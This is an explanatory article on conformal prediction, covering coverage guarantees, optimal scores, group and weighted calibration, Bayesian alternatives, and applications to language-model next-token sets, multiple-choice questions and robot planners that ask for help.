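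This is the same set as before. When the candidate is the true label, the null hypothesis is true, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, which is the coverage guarantee. A candidate stays in the set because the evidence against it is too weak to reject it, which is weaker than having evidence in its favour. The p-value of 0.35 doesn't mean the animal has a 35% chance of being a fox squirrel.

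No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), because the count always includes the new example. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, calls this the "fundamental limitation of conformal prediction". With eight calibration examples, the minimum is 1/9, above 10%, so a 90% set has to contain every candidate.

### Universality

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) defines the null hypothesis of this test as the claim that all n + 1 examples, with y filled in as the new label, are exchangeable. Statisticians have often described it instead as "the new label is y". Exchangeability is a hypothesis about a probability distribution, which is the kind classical testing theory deals with, so theorems from that theory apply directly.

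Any method whose sets have at least 1 − α coverage under every exchangeable distribution is a conformal method with some score. This property, called universality, was already known, and the paper gives a short proof from results that go back to the 1930s.

An example shows why any procedure that guarantees 90% coverage for all exchangeable data must be conformal, even if we don't know how it works. Suppose we shuffle any 20 labelled photographs, hide the last label and run the procedure. The shuffled photographs are exchangeable, so the procedure can miss the hidden label in at most 10% of the orderings. We then run a permutation test whose statistic is 1 if the procedure misses and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordering with a miss, the p-value is the share of orderings with misses, which is at most 10%, so the test rejects. For any other ordering, the p-value is 1, so the test doesn't reject.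 The test therefore excludes exactly the labels that the procedure excludes, so the procedure is conformal.

The score in this argument may depend on the order of the calibration examples. Tibshirani and colleagues show that a procedure that doesn't depend on this order has the usual form, with a score that doesn't depend on it either.

The theorem assumes that coverage must hold under *every* exchangeable distribution. Stronger assumptions allow other methods. For example, the standard prediction interval from linear regression assumes a linear relationship and normally distributed errors with constant spread. If those assumptions hold, the 90% interval has exactly 90% coverage without being conformal.

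Assuming independent draws from one source is also stronger than assuming exchangeability. Twenty fixed photographs in random order are exchangeable but not independent, so the shuffling argument doesn't apply to a procedure whose coverage is guaranteed only for independent draws. Vovk reviews an earlier result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman, who showed that conformal prediction loses little efficiency even compared with such procedures. Their result couldn't be used on actual data sets because it contained unspecified constants. Vovk's restatement, which has no such constants, is that any method valid for independent draws can be turned into a conformal one without much loss of efficiency.

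### The optimal score

Universality leaves open which score to use. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the smallest average set size comes from the score

s(x, y) = 1 / p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the true probability of label y for input x, or the probability density if the outcome is a number. No other method with guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable data has smaller sets on average, whatever the number of calibration examples.

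The proof treats set size as a property of a hypothesis test. If there are four possible labels and the average set holds two, a label picked at random has a 50% chance of being in the set. The smallest sets therefore come from the test that rejects random labels most often while rejecting the true label at most 10% of the time. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, the best test between two fully specified distributions rejects the null hypothesis where the data are most probable under the alternative relative to the null. A random label (the alternative) has the same probability whatever the input, while a true label (the null) has probability p(y | x), so this ratio is largest where p(y | x) is smallest.

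For a classifier, this score ranks candidates in the same order as one minus the probability, so one minus the probability, the simplest score, is also optimal if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Earlier work, including that of Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, reached the same ranking for a known distribution or an unlimited sample. Hoff in 2023 and Koning and van Meer in 2025 obtained finite-sample versions before Tibshirani and colleagues, who present theirs as a simpler derivation.

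The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, random tie-breaking, and a p(y | x) that is known exactly and never zero. No user knows the exact probabilities, so in practice the theorem is a reason to estimate them as well as possible. Even someone who knew them would
 still calibrate under the theorem, because it compares only methods whose coverage would hold if the supposed probabilities were wrong.

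The optimal score also minimises only the average size of the sets, which can make coverage uneven across inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues compared it with the residual divided by its typical size, using 500 simulated points whose noise grew with the input. They gave both scores the true mean and noise level. The scaled residual's intervals were about 12.5% wider on average, mostly because the optimal score narrowed its intervals where the noise was high, which lowers coverage on those inputs. The researchers also derive the known result that no method can guarantee coverage at every individual input without making its sets uselessly large.

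## What does the guarantee not promise?

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over inputs, so coverage can be much higher for some inputs than for others. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrated this with two groups of people, group A with 90% of the population and group B with 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for people in group A and never for people in group B, the coverage is exactly 90% and the guarantee holds.

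### Coverage at every input

Per-input coverage, which the literature calls conditional coverage, would protect that patient. It requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each individual input for all data. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a version of this result with two assumptions. The first is that the method has per-input coverage for independent draws from any distribution. The second is that no exact input value has a positive probability, as with a continuous measurement. Under these assumptions, at every input, each possible label must be in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α.

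For a classifier with four classes and a 90% target, this means an average of at least 3.6 labels per set. For a numerical answer, the average length of the interval is infinite. A program that ignores the data does just as well by returning all four labels with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise, which gives 90% coverage at every input.

The proof compares two situations that are hard to tell apart from the data. Suppose a method has 1,000 recorded house sales and must predict the price of a house whose exact floor area matches no earlier sale. A second market is identical except that one sale in a million is a house with exactly this floor area, and such houses always sell for £5 million. The chance that the 1,000 recorded sales include one of these houses is at most 0.1%. In the second market, per-input coverage requires the interval for this floor area to contain £5 million at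 least 90% of the time. Since the data are almost always the same in both markets, the interval in the ordinary market must contain £5 million at least 89.9% of the time. Making the special sales rarer raises this bound towards 90%, and the same argument works for any other price.

A method that guarantees per-input coverage for every distribution can't give short intervals even on easy data, such as prices that vary smoothly with floor area. Stronger assumptions avoid the problem. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the standard interval from linear regression has exact coverage at every input if its assumptions hold.

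### Calibration by group

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for each of a few large groups. The user sorts the calibration examples into groups, computes a threshold for each, and applies the threshold for the new input's group. Within a group, the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the rank proof still applies.

Suppose a zoo has 900 calibration photographs taken by day and 100 taken at night, and it sets a separate threshold for each group. With a 90% target, the daytime threshold is the 811th smallest of the 900 daytime scores, and the night threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 night scores. Coverage is then at least 90% for each group.

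Equal coverage across groups can make the sets larger. In the earlier example, half the photographs were clear and half were blurred. A single threshold gave 99% coverage on the clear ones and 81% on the blurred ones, with an average of 1.5 labels per set. With a separate threshold for each group, the clear photographs still get one label, but the blurred ones need three instead of two to reach 90%, so the average rises to two.

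The user must choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores, and each group needs enough calibration examples. With a 90% target and only eight examples in a group, the prediction set includes every candidate. Finer groups describe each input more closely but leave fewer examples for setting each threshold, so the groups can't be narrowed to single inputs.

Groups can also depend on the label. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical classifier that should have 95% coverage both for patients with cancer and for patients without it. The new patient's label is unknown, so the procedure compares each candidate label only with the calibration examples that have that label. A rare disease with too few calibration cases therefore appears in every prediction set. The general method, in which groups may depend on the input, the label or both, is called Mondrian conformal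 prediction.

A user who can't name the groups in advance can raise the overall coverage target instead. If the sets miss the true label at most 1% of the time, any group that makes up at least 10% of the population has a miss rate of at most 10%, even if every miss falls in that group. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this solution trivial, because it makes the sets more cautious everywhere instead of adapting them to hard inputs. A 99% target also requires at least 99 calibration examples before the sets can exclude any label.

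### One calibration set, one coverage

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but most users draw only one. Once the threshold is fixed, the share of future sets that contain the true label is a fixed number, and it may be above or below the target. Vovk's 2012 paper gave the distribution of this number. For independent draws from one source and scores without ties, the coverage follows the law

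Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A Beta distribution describes a random number between 0 and 1.

The Beta law above comes from replacing each score with its level, the share of all future scores at or below it. Whatever the model, the levels of n independent scores behave like n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the level of the threshold, which is the k-th smallest of these numbers, with k = n + 1 − l, so it follows the Beta law. If scores can tie, the coverage tends to be higher than under this law.

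A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b) and variance ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)). For n = 100 and α = 0.1, l is 10 and the distribution is Beta(91, 10). Its variance is 910/(101² × 102), or about 0.00087, so its standard deviation is about 0.03. For n = 1,000 and the same α, the distribution is Beta(901, 100) and the standard deviation is about 0.01.

| Calibration examples | Law at α = 0.1 | Mean coverage | Standard deviation |
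|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 90.0% | 6.5 points |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | Beta(9001, 1000) | 90.0% | 0.3 points |

With 1,000 examples, the coverage is usually between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that many examples sufficient for most purposes. The worked example has only 19 photographs, so the risk of low coverage is higher. Its coverage has about an 8% chance of falling below 80%, which happens if at least 18 of the 19 scores come from the lowest 80% of the score distribution.

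With a larger calibration set, coverage varies less from one calibration set to another, but it still doesn't reliably exceed the target. Even with 1,000 examples, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%, usually by a small amount. A user who wants more assurance can raise the threshold. Using the 913th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 901st raises the probability of at least 90% coverage from about 52% to more than 90%. This also raises the average coverage to 91.2%, which makes the prediction sets slightly larger.

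This control over a single calibration set is an advantage of split conformal prediction. The textbook proves that full conformal prediction has no such general protection. For any distribution with finely varying inputs, there is a score for which coverage drops to zero on a fraction of nearly α of large data sets. Higher coverage on the other data sets keeps the average at the guaranteed level. The score in the proof is highly artificial, and the authors expect that the scores people use in practice will often behave well.

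### When the data drift

Both the guarantee and the Beta law assume that the new examples come from the same source as the calibration examples. Vovk quotes Glenn Shafer's reminder that Leibniz objected to this assumption in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, on the grounds that causes change over time and probabilities change with them. Exchangeability can also fail without such changes, for example because successive tokens in a text depend on one another.

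Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the mix of inputs by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a classifier for medical scans that a hospital calibrates on 50% infants and 50% adults, although only 5% of its future patients are infants. Each infant's score gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and each adult's gets 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new patient's weight. This restores coverage of at least 90%, but only if the relationship between scans and diseases hasn't changed and the weights are exactly right. A hospital that must estimate the weights loses the exact guarantee. Unequal weights also make the coverage more variable. In this example, 1,000 calibration scans have an effective sample size of about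 550, by the usual formula of the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

If the change is gradual and unknown, the user can give recent examples more weight, for instance by using only the last 100. The guarantee then becomes

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of example i as a share of the total and εᵢ is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the new example. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose it grows by 0.0001 with each step into the past. Equal weights on the last 1,000 examples guarantee about 80% coverage, while using only the last 100 guarantees about 89%. In practice nobody knows the distances, so the formula supports the choice of recent data without giving the user a number to rely on.

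Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error level after every prediction instead of estimating how the data have changed. Let αₜ be the working error level at step t, and let errₜ be 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 if it doesn't. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. If the working level falls to zero or below, the method returns every candidate, so it can't miss. If the level reaches one, the method returns an empty set and must miss. The level therefore always stays between −0.01 and 1.01. Adding up all the updates shows that, starting from α₁ = 0.1, the share of misses after T predictions differs from 10% by at most 91/T. After 10,000 predictions the difference is less than one percentage point.

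This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent, because its proof doesn't rely on probability. But it applies only to the long-run share of misses and gives no probability for the next prediction. A temperature forecaster could miss every day of a heatwave and still meet the bound by giving needlessly wide intervals for months. The method also needs the true label after each prediction, which is available the next day in weather forecasting but never in many other applications.

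### What to believe about one set

Even when every assumption holds, coverage is not the probability that a particular set contains the true label. It describes the procedure before its output is known. For example, a program that returns the full set of labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage. Once we see its output, however, the chance that the set contains the true label is 100% if it is the full set and 0% if it is empty.

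Useful conformal methods can also return empty sets, which never contain the right label, and the size of a non-empty set can indicate how reliable it is. With the single cut-off for clear and blurred photographs, sets with one label contain the right label 99% of the time, and sets with two labels contain it 81% of the time. A user who sees a two-label set should therefore expect it to be right 81% of the time, although the overall coverage is 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking for such differences by grouping labelled test cases by set size and computing the coverage for each group.

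A person who knows nothing that distinguishes this case from the others might reasonably treat the coverage as the chance that this set contains the correct answer. That judgement depends on what the person knows and doesn't follow from the theorem. Someone who recognises the animal, or knows the camera was faulty, has good reason to use a different probability.

Frequentist statistics interprets probability as long-run frequency, which describes many trials rather than a single one. Vovk recalls that Kolmogorov also adopted a non-frequentist rule for single trials, Cournot's principle, under which we can be practically certain that an event with a very small probability will not occur. A 10% chance of a miss is too large for the principle to apply. With α = 0.001, a user could treat a miss as practically impossible before seeing the prediction set, but this requires at least 999 calibration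 examples and usually makes prediction sets much larger. Even then, if the set turns out to be empty, the user knows that a miss has occurred.

### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian statistics directly gives a probability for the particular case. The user starts with a model and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's unknown parameters, and updates the prior with the observed data. This gives a probability for each possible label of the new input. A 90% credible set contains labels whose probabilities total at least 90%.

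*The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) compares conformal coverage with the probability assigned to a Bayesian credible set. Coverage is a probability over both the sample and the new observation, and it must reach the target for every distribution the data could have. The credible set's probability is conditional on the observed data and depends on the model and the prior.

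Suppose a Bayesian model gives the photograph from the worked example 0.55 for fox squirrel, 0.25 for grey squirrel, 0.15 for marmot and 0.05 for beaver. The 90% credible set contains the first three labels, which total 0.95. A user who accepts the model and the prior can say that this animal has a 95% chance of being one of the three. The conformal set, with its threshold of 0.83, contains only the two squirrels. Conformal prediction gives no probability that this particular set contains the right label, but its 90% coverage over many photographs holds even if the model is wrong.

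The case for the Bayesian view is that people make decisions about particular cases. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut about to leave for Mars. A confidence statement about the average life of imaginary spacecraft would be little comfort to the astronaut, who wants the probability that the actual spacecraft will last. Bayesian methods can also use knowledge from outside the sample. Deliu and Liseo cite official statistics for small areas, where each area has few observations, so estimates must draw on data from other areas.

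The objection to Bayesian prediction sets is that their stated probability is only as good as the model and the prior. *CBMA* (2025) describes Bayesian predictions as coherent beliefs but notes that their sets are poorly calibrated in the frequentist sense. Deliu and Liseo report the criticism that credible sets can easily have too much or too little coverage unless the model is correct, which is rarely certain, and that strong priors make this worse. They mention that the US Food and Drug Administration requires researchers to show explicit control of error rates in clinical trials, even those with a Bayesian design. A regulator has good reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the applicant's prior.

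A user can combine the two approaches by using minus the Bayesian model's probability as the nonconformity score. The conformal sets then have their usual coverage whatever the model and the prior. If the model is right and some technical conditions hold, they are also the smallest on average among conformal sets with that coverage. But conformal calibration changes which labels are in the set, so the set may no longer have 90% probability under the model. In the example, the two squirrel labels have a total probability of only 0.80.

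*Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) applies conformal prediction inside a Bayesian analysis. It uses random draws from the posterior, the updated distribution over the unknown quantities, as the calibration set. The resulting set contains at least 90% of the posterior's probability on average over such draws. This guarantee is about the posterior, so the set can still fail to contain the true values if the model behind the posterior is wrong.

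### A Bayesian reading of the threshold

Snell and Griffiths keep the conformal procedure and give its threshold a Bayesian interpretation. They treat the levels of the calibration scores as unknown and assign a distribution to the gaps between them. For prediction sets, the resulting distribution of coverage is Vovk's Beta law. Vovk uses the law to describe how coverage varies across calibration sets, while Snell and Griffiths use it to describe what a user should believe about coverage after seeing one calibration set. Ordinary conformal prediction chooses the threshold so that the mean of this distribution reaches the target. Snell and Griffiths' alternative requires coverage to reach the target with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With independent data and no ties, this is the same calculation that moved the threshold from the 901st score to the 913th for a probability of 90%.

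They tested their rule on a more general task, keeping the average loss below a limit, where the loss can be any bounded measure of error. In 10,000 simulated trials with ten calibration examples each, the average loss exceeded the limit in 20.92% of trials with the conformal rule and 0.11% with theirs. The conformal result is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only the loss averaged over all trials, and that was 0.34 against a limit of 0.40. The new rule was allowed to exceed the limit in 5% of trials, so it was much more cautious than it needed to be. It was more useful on photographs containing several objects, with 1,000 calibration examples. There it reduced the share of trials over the limit from 43.76% to 5.11%, while the average set grew only from 2.93 to 3.04 labels.

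The Bayesian interpretation assumes that the gaps follow the same known distribution after the scores are seen as before. A strong prior would undermine this assumption. Someone who already knew how the scores were distributed would know the coverage exactly and would not need the Beta law. The method also requires the new data to be drawn independently from the same source as the calibration data. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) identifies this requirement as the limit of the construction.

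The method also doesn't give Jaynes's astronaut the probability he wanted, because it takes the calibration set as given but still averages over new inputs. A user can learn that the threshold has a 95% chance of producing sets that contain the right animal for at least 90% of future photographs, but not how likely the set for this particular photograph is to contain it.

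## How does it work for language models when the right next token is known?

Nobody has to label examples by hand for a language model, because in existing text the label at every position is the next token. The rest of the procedure is the same as for photographs.

Coverage then measures how often the prediction set contains the token the writer used, even if what they wrote is false. If a web page says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the label after "the capital of Australia is" is "Sydney", and a prediction set that contains "Canberra" but not "Sydney" counts as a miss. The set also depends on how a sentence could be worded. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) reports a set containing "Paris", "the", "a" and "located" for the prompt "The capital of France is". The last three are included because a writer could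 also continue with "a city" or "located in".

### Top-p sets on Wikipedia text

Many programs choose the next token by nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, then draws one of them at random. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) tested whether the set kept with p = 0.9 contains the actual next token 90% of the time. The study ran OPT, a family of open language models from Meta with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. The sentences gave 245,923 positions, each with a full list of token probabilities and a known next token.

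The researchers sorted these positions by entropy, which is zero if one token has all the probability and high if thousands of tokens share it. They divided the positions into ten bands of equal size and computed a separate threshold for each band, using the cumulative-probability score without its random term. They called a model overconfident if the threshold q̂ was above the coverage target, for example above 0.9 for 90% coverage. By this test, the models were overconfident at every target, and the larger ones slightly more so. The highest thresholds were in the low-entropy bands, where the model seemed most certain.

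The test is biased because leaving out the random term can push q̂ above 0.9 even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model always gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, and these probabilities are correct. The author's token scores 0.95 in 95% of cases and 1.00 in the rest, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.95. Because this is above 0.9, the model wrongly appears overconfident.

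With the random term, a calibrated model's threshold would be 0.90. Omitting the term raises each score by up to the token's own probability, so the threshold rises a lot where one token has most of the probability and hardly at all where thousands of tokens share it. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have its highest thresholds in the low-entropy bands. If larger models give more probability to their top token, the same bias could make them look worse calibrated than smaller ones.

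Counting how often the top-p sets contain the author's token is better evidence. Each set has at least 90% of the model's probability, so a calibrated model's sets would contain the author's token at least 90% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the sets from the model with 350 million parameters contained it less than 90% of the time, which indicates overconfidence.

The shortfall may be small on other text. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) reports coverage of 89.1% for the same model on web pages with p = 0.9. Coverage was 89.5% for the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, so calibration was no worse in the larger of these two models.

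Ravfogel and colleagues also used their thresholds to generate text. The 350-million-parameter model continued 1,000 prompts of 35 words each for up to 200 tokens, using the threshold for the current entropy band at each token. MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.933 with these thresholds and 0.920 with ordinary top-p sampling. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference text, was 0.840 with the thresholds and 0.843 with top-p sampling. The calibrated thresholds therefore made little difference to text quality. These scores don't measure coverage, because free generation has no known right next token.

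### Dependence between tokens

The rank proof doesn't apply to a calibration set made of all the tokens in each sentence, because successive tokens in a text depend on one another.

Ravfogel and colleagues defended their use of such data in two ways. The first was a 2022 theorem about processes in which distant points are nearly independent. For these, ordinary conformal prediction has coverage of at least 1 − α − η, where η depends on how quickly the dependence fades. They conceded that η is hard to know or bound. Part of their evidence that language behaves this way came from the LSTM, an older type of network whose predictions depended on roughly the last 200 words. They considered it reasonable to assume the same of newer models.

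As a second defence, they repeated the calibration with a single random token from each sentence, which makes the examples nearly independent, and obtained similar thresholds. Ten thousand sentences give about 1,000 tokens per band, enough to keep the standard deviation of coverage near one percentage point. The experiment supports the usual guarantee for one random token from a new Wikipedia sentence, but it doesn't guarantee that the sets for a whole sentence will all contain the author's tokens.

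Ulmer and colleagues instead used a different calibration set for each token. They first ran the model on reference text and stored, for each position, the score of the actual next token and the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. At each new position, their method finds the 100 stored positions with the most similar hidden states. It then computes a threshold from their scores, weighting a stored position at squared distance d² by exp(−d²/τ), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

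They calibrated OPT on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested it on 1,000 sentences from web pages, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives the actual coverage and the average set size as a share of the vocabulary.

| Method | Coverage, 350M model | Set size, 350M model | Coverage, 1.3B model | Set size, 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 89.1% | 5% | 89.5% | 5% |
| Thresholds by entropy band | 99.1% | 90% | 99.1% | 88% |
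| Nearest neighbours | 94.3% | 17% | 95.4% | 20% |

The entropy-band sets are nearly useless because they contain most of the vocabulary. Ulmer and colleagues argue that positions with similar entropy can come from unrelated text and so make poor calibration examples. But this can't fully explain coverage of 99.1%, because even a poor score gives coverage close to 90% when the data are exchangeable and there are few ties. The change from Wikipedia to web pages or some detail of the implementation may have contributed.

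The nearest-neighbour sets were much smaller, but still more than three times the size of the plain top-p sets, whose coverage nearly reached the target. The main advantage of the nearest-neighbour sets was more even coverage. For the smaller model, when the sets were grouped by size, the lowest coverage in any group was 80% with nearest neighbours and 71% with top-p. When the researchers added random noise to the model's input, the nearest-neighbour sets grew and their coverage stayed close to the target, while the top-p sets stayed about the same size and lost coverage.

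The method did worse in translation, where coverage ranged from 83% to 91% depending on the model, the language pair and the distance measure. Its theoretical guarantee doesn't rule this out because it depends on unknown distances, as the guarantee for drifting data does. The researchers also acknowledge that their proof requires weights that don't depend on the data, whereas the method's weights do. The evidence for the method's coverage therefore comes from experiments.

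Ulmer and colleagues fed the reference text into the model token by token and checked whether each prediction set contained the next token. They note that coverage can't be measured in free generation. Their translation test resembles a program that suggests the next word to a human translator, whose choice later supplies the label.

### The problem of large vocabularies

OPT has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even a top-p set with 5% of them has about 2,500 tokens. Kotla and Kotla studied this problem with Gemma-2B, an open model from Google with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The labels were the first tokens of the reference answers to 5,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. They used 3,000 questions for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

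With the cumulative-probability score and a 90% coverage target, the threshold was 0.9847. The sets included the right next token 91.2% of the time and contained 847 tokens on average. As on ImageNet, many improbable candidates inflated the sets.

Kotla and Kotla made two changes. First, they removed from the vocabulary 1,847 tokens that can't appear in ordinary text, such as padding markers, and 198,432 tokens that never received a probability above 0.00001 on 1,000 separate validation examples. This left 55,721 tokens. Second, they lowered the temperature, a number by which the program divides the raw scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the unlikely ones lose almost all their probability.

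| Method | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 91.2% | 847 |
| Restricted vocabulary | 90.8% | 142 |
| Temperature of 0.1 | 76.4% | 3.1 |
| Both changes | 89.7% | 4.3 |

Coverage holds when the vocabulary is restricted. Kotla and Kotla prove that it is at least 0.9 times the probability that the right token is retained, and the right token was always retained in their validation examples. A simpler argument makes that check unnecessary. If the calibration step gives every removed token the worst possible score, the restriction is part of the score function, and any score function fixed before calibration gives valid sets.

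The researchers tried five temperatures on the calibration set and kept 0.1. The exact guarantee therefore no longer holds, but tuning one number on 3,000 examples should do little harm.

The coverage of 76.4% is a much more serious problem. Conformal prediction should reach about 90% at any temperature, because it recomputes the threshold from the new scores. Kotla and Kotla instead conclude that a low temperature makes coverage fail unless the vocabulary is also restricted. With 3,000 calibration and 2,000 test examples, coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so 76.4% is about 16 standard deviations too low. Coverage may have been low because the researchers kept a threshold from another temperature. The same objection applies to the 72.3% they report at a temperature of 0.05 with the restricted vocabulary.

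The last two rows of the table should also be almost identical, but their reported coverage differs by 13 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.1, the removed tokens have almost no probability, so removing them should hardly change any score.

Other figures conflict as well. Kotla and Kotla report that an average of 3,247 tokens had a probability above 0.00001. At least 2,247 of these rank below the top 1,000, so their combined probability must be at least 2.2%. But the paper reports a total of only 0.031% for all tokens outside the top 1,000.

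The choice of score may also have caused part of the original problem. According to the paper, exact coverage requires the random term, but its algorithm leaves it out, which raises the threshold. The study also didn't test the one-minus-probability score or the penalty on low-ranked candidates that worked on ImageNet. A better score could plausibly make next-token sets much smaller, but the figure of 4.3 tokens is unreliable until someone repeats the experiment with a fresh threshold for each method.

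### An answer letter as the next token

A multiple-choice question limits the candidate tokens to a few answer letters instead of the whole vocabulary. If the prompt lists four answers and ends with "The correct answer is option:", the next token should be A, B, C or D. The label comes from the answer key, so if the key is right, coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer.

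Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested this with LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta. They used 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with at least 100 questions per subject. For each question, they applied softmax to the model's raw scores for the four answer letters only. Because the model was sensitive to the wording of the prompt, they averaged the probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different example question. The nonconformity score was one minus the averaged probability. They calibrated on a random half of each subject's questions, tested on the other half, and repeated this 100 times.

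Average coverage reached the 90% target in every subject. The average set size ranged from 2.4 answers for marketing to 3.7 for formal logic. Random scores would need sets averaging 3.6 of the four answers to reach 90% coverage, so the sets for formal logic, college chemistry and machine learning were about as large as they would have been without any information from the model. In the easier subjects, the model was much more accurate on questions with only one answer in the set than on questions overall, so a user could accept those answers and send the other questions to a person.

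Calibrating on one subject and testing on another breaks exchangeability. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold on high school computer science and applied it to business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%. Coverage fell less between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

Small calibration sets were another limitation. A subject with 100 questions leaves 50 for calibration, and the coverage of a single threshold then has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, by Vovk's Beta law. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) pools 16 MMLU categories into one calibration set and tests each category separately. Pooling makes the threshold more stable, but coverage can be too low in the hard subjects. *API Is Enough* (2024) adapts conformal prediction to models whose raw scores users can't see.

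### A robot that asks for help

A robot can use the same idea to decide when to ask a question. Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner called KnowNo for such cases.

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible actions, A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
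2. The model chooses among the five letters, and the program records the probability of each letter as the next token.
3. The program builds a prediction set, using one minus the probability as the score.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the set.

Having the model choose a letter avoids a bias against longer descriptions of an action. The probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so longer descriptions tend to score worse regardless of their merit.

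The threshold comes from 400 scenarios in which a person has marked the intended action. Labelling them took about 1.5 hours for tasks with a single decision and four hours for longer tasks. Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the one calibration set they had, so they used the Beta distribution to make the threshold stricter. For a target of 85% with 99% confidence, this lowers the working error level from 15% to about 11%.

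If people always answer the robot's questions correctly, the guarantee means that it chooses the right action at the target rate, because it can then choose wrongly only when the set leaves out the right option. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises this assumption because some questions are hard for users to answer. The guarantee also does not cover physical mistakes. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85% and the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for a method that added options until their uncalibrated probabilities reached a fixed total. Both methods produced the same share of right plans.

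With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, the planner asked for help more often but chose the right plan about as often. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B, whatever the options were. The planner needed help in 86% of cases and chose the right plan in 87%.

Longer tasks raise the problem of dependence again, because each action changes the scene for the next decision. Separate sets for each step would also give a weak guarantee for the whole task. If three sets each miss at most 10% of the time, at least one could miss in up to 30% of tasks. *CoVeR* (2025) describes earlier text-generation methods that calibrate step by step, and criticises them for depending on how good the search for candidate continuations is.

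Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one calibration example and score it by the step where the right option has the lowest probability. If the right options receive probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the task's score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The tasks are independent draws even though the steps within them are not, so the rank proof applies to the task scores. The robot then uses the threshold from these scores at every step. If a new task's score is at or below the threshold, each right option's score is too, so the set at every step contains the right option.

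They tested this on a robot arm sorting toy food, with a target of 75%. Over 50 trials, the plans were right in 76% and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. Without help, it completed 38%. But it had to interrupt the user often, asking for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

Later work has tried to reduce how often the model asks for help. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to produce smaller sets. During training, they repeatedly recomputed the conformal threshold and penalised the model when the set contained both the right action and a strong rival. In a simulated grid world with six possible actions and a 95% target, the untrained model asked for help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and the new method reduced it to 9.7%. The model completed 41.2% of tasks without any help after ordinary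 training and 49.8% after the new method. Coverage was 98.7% with both.

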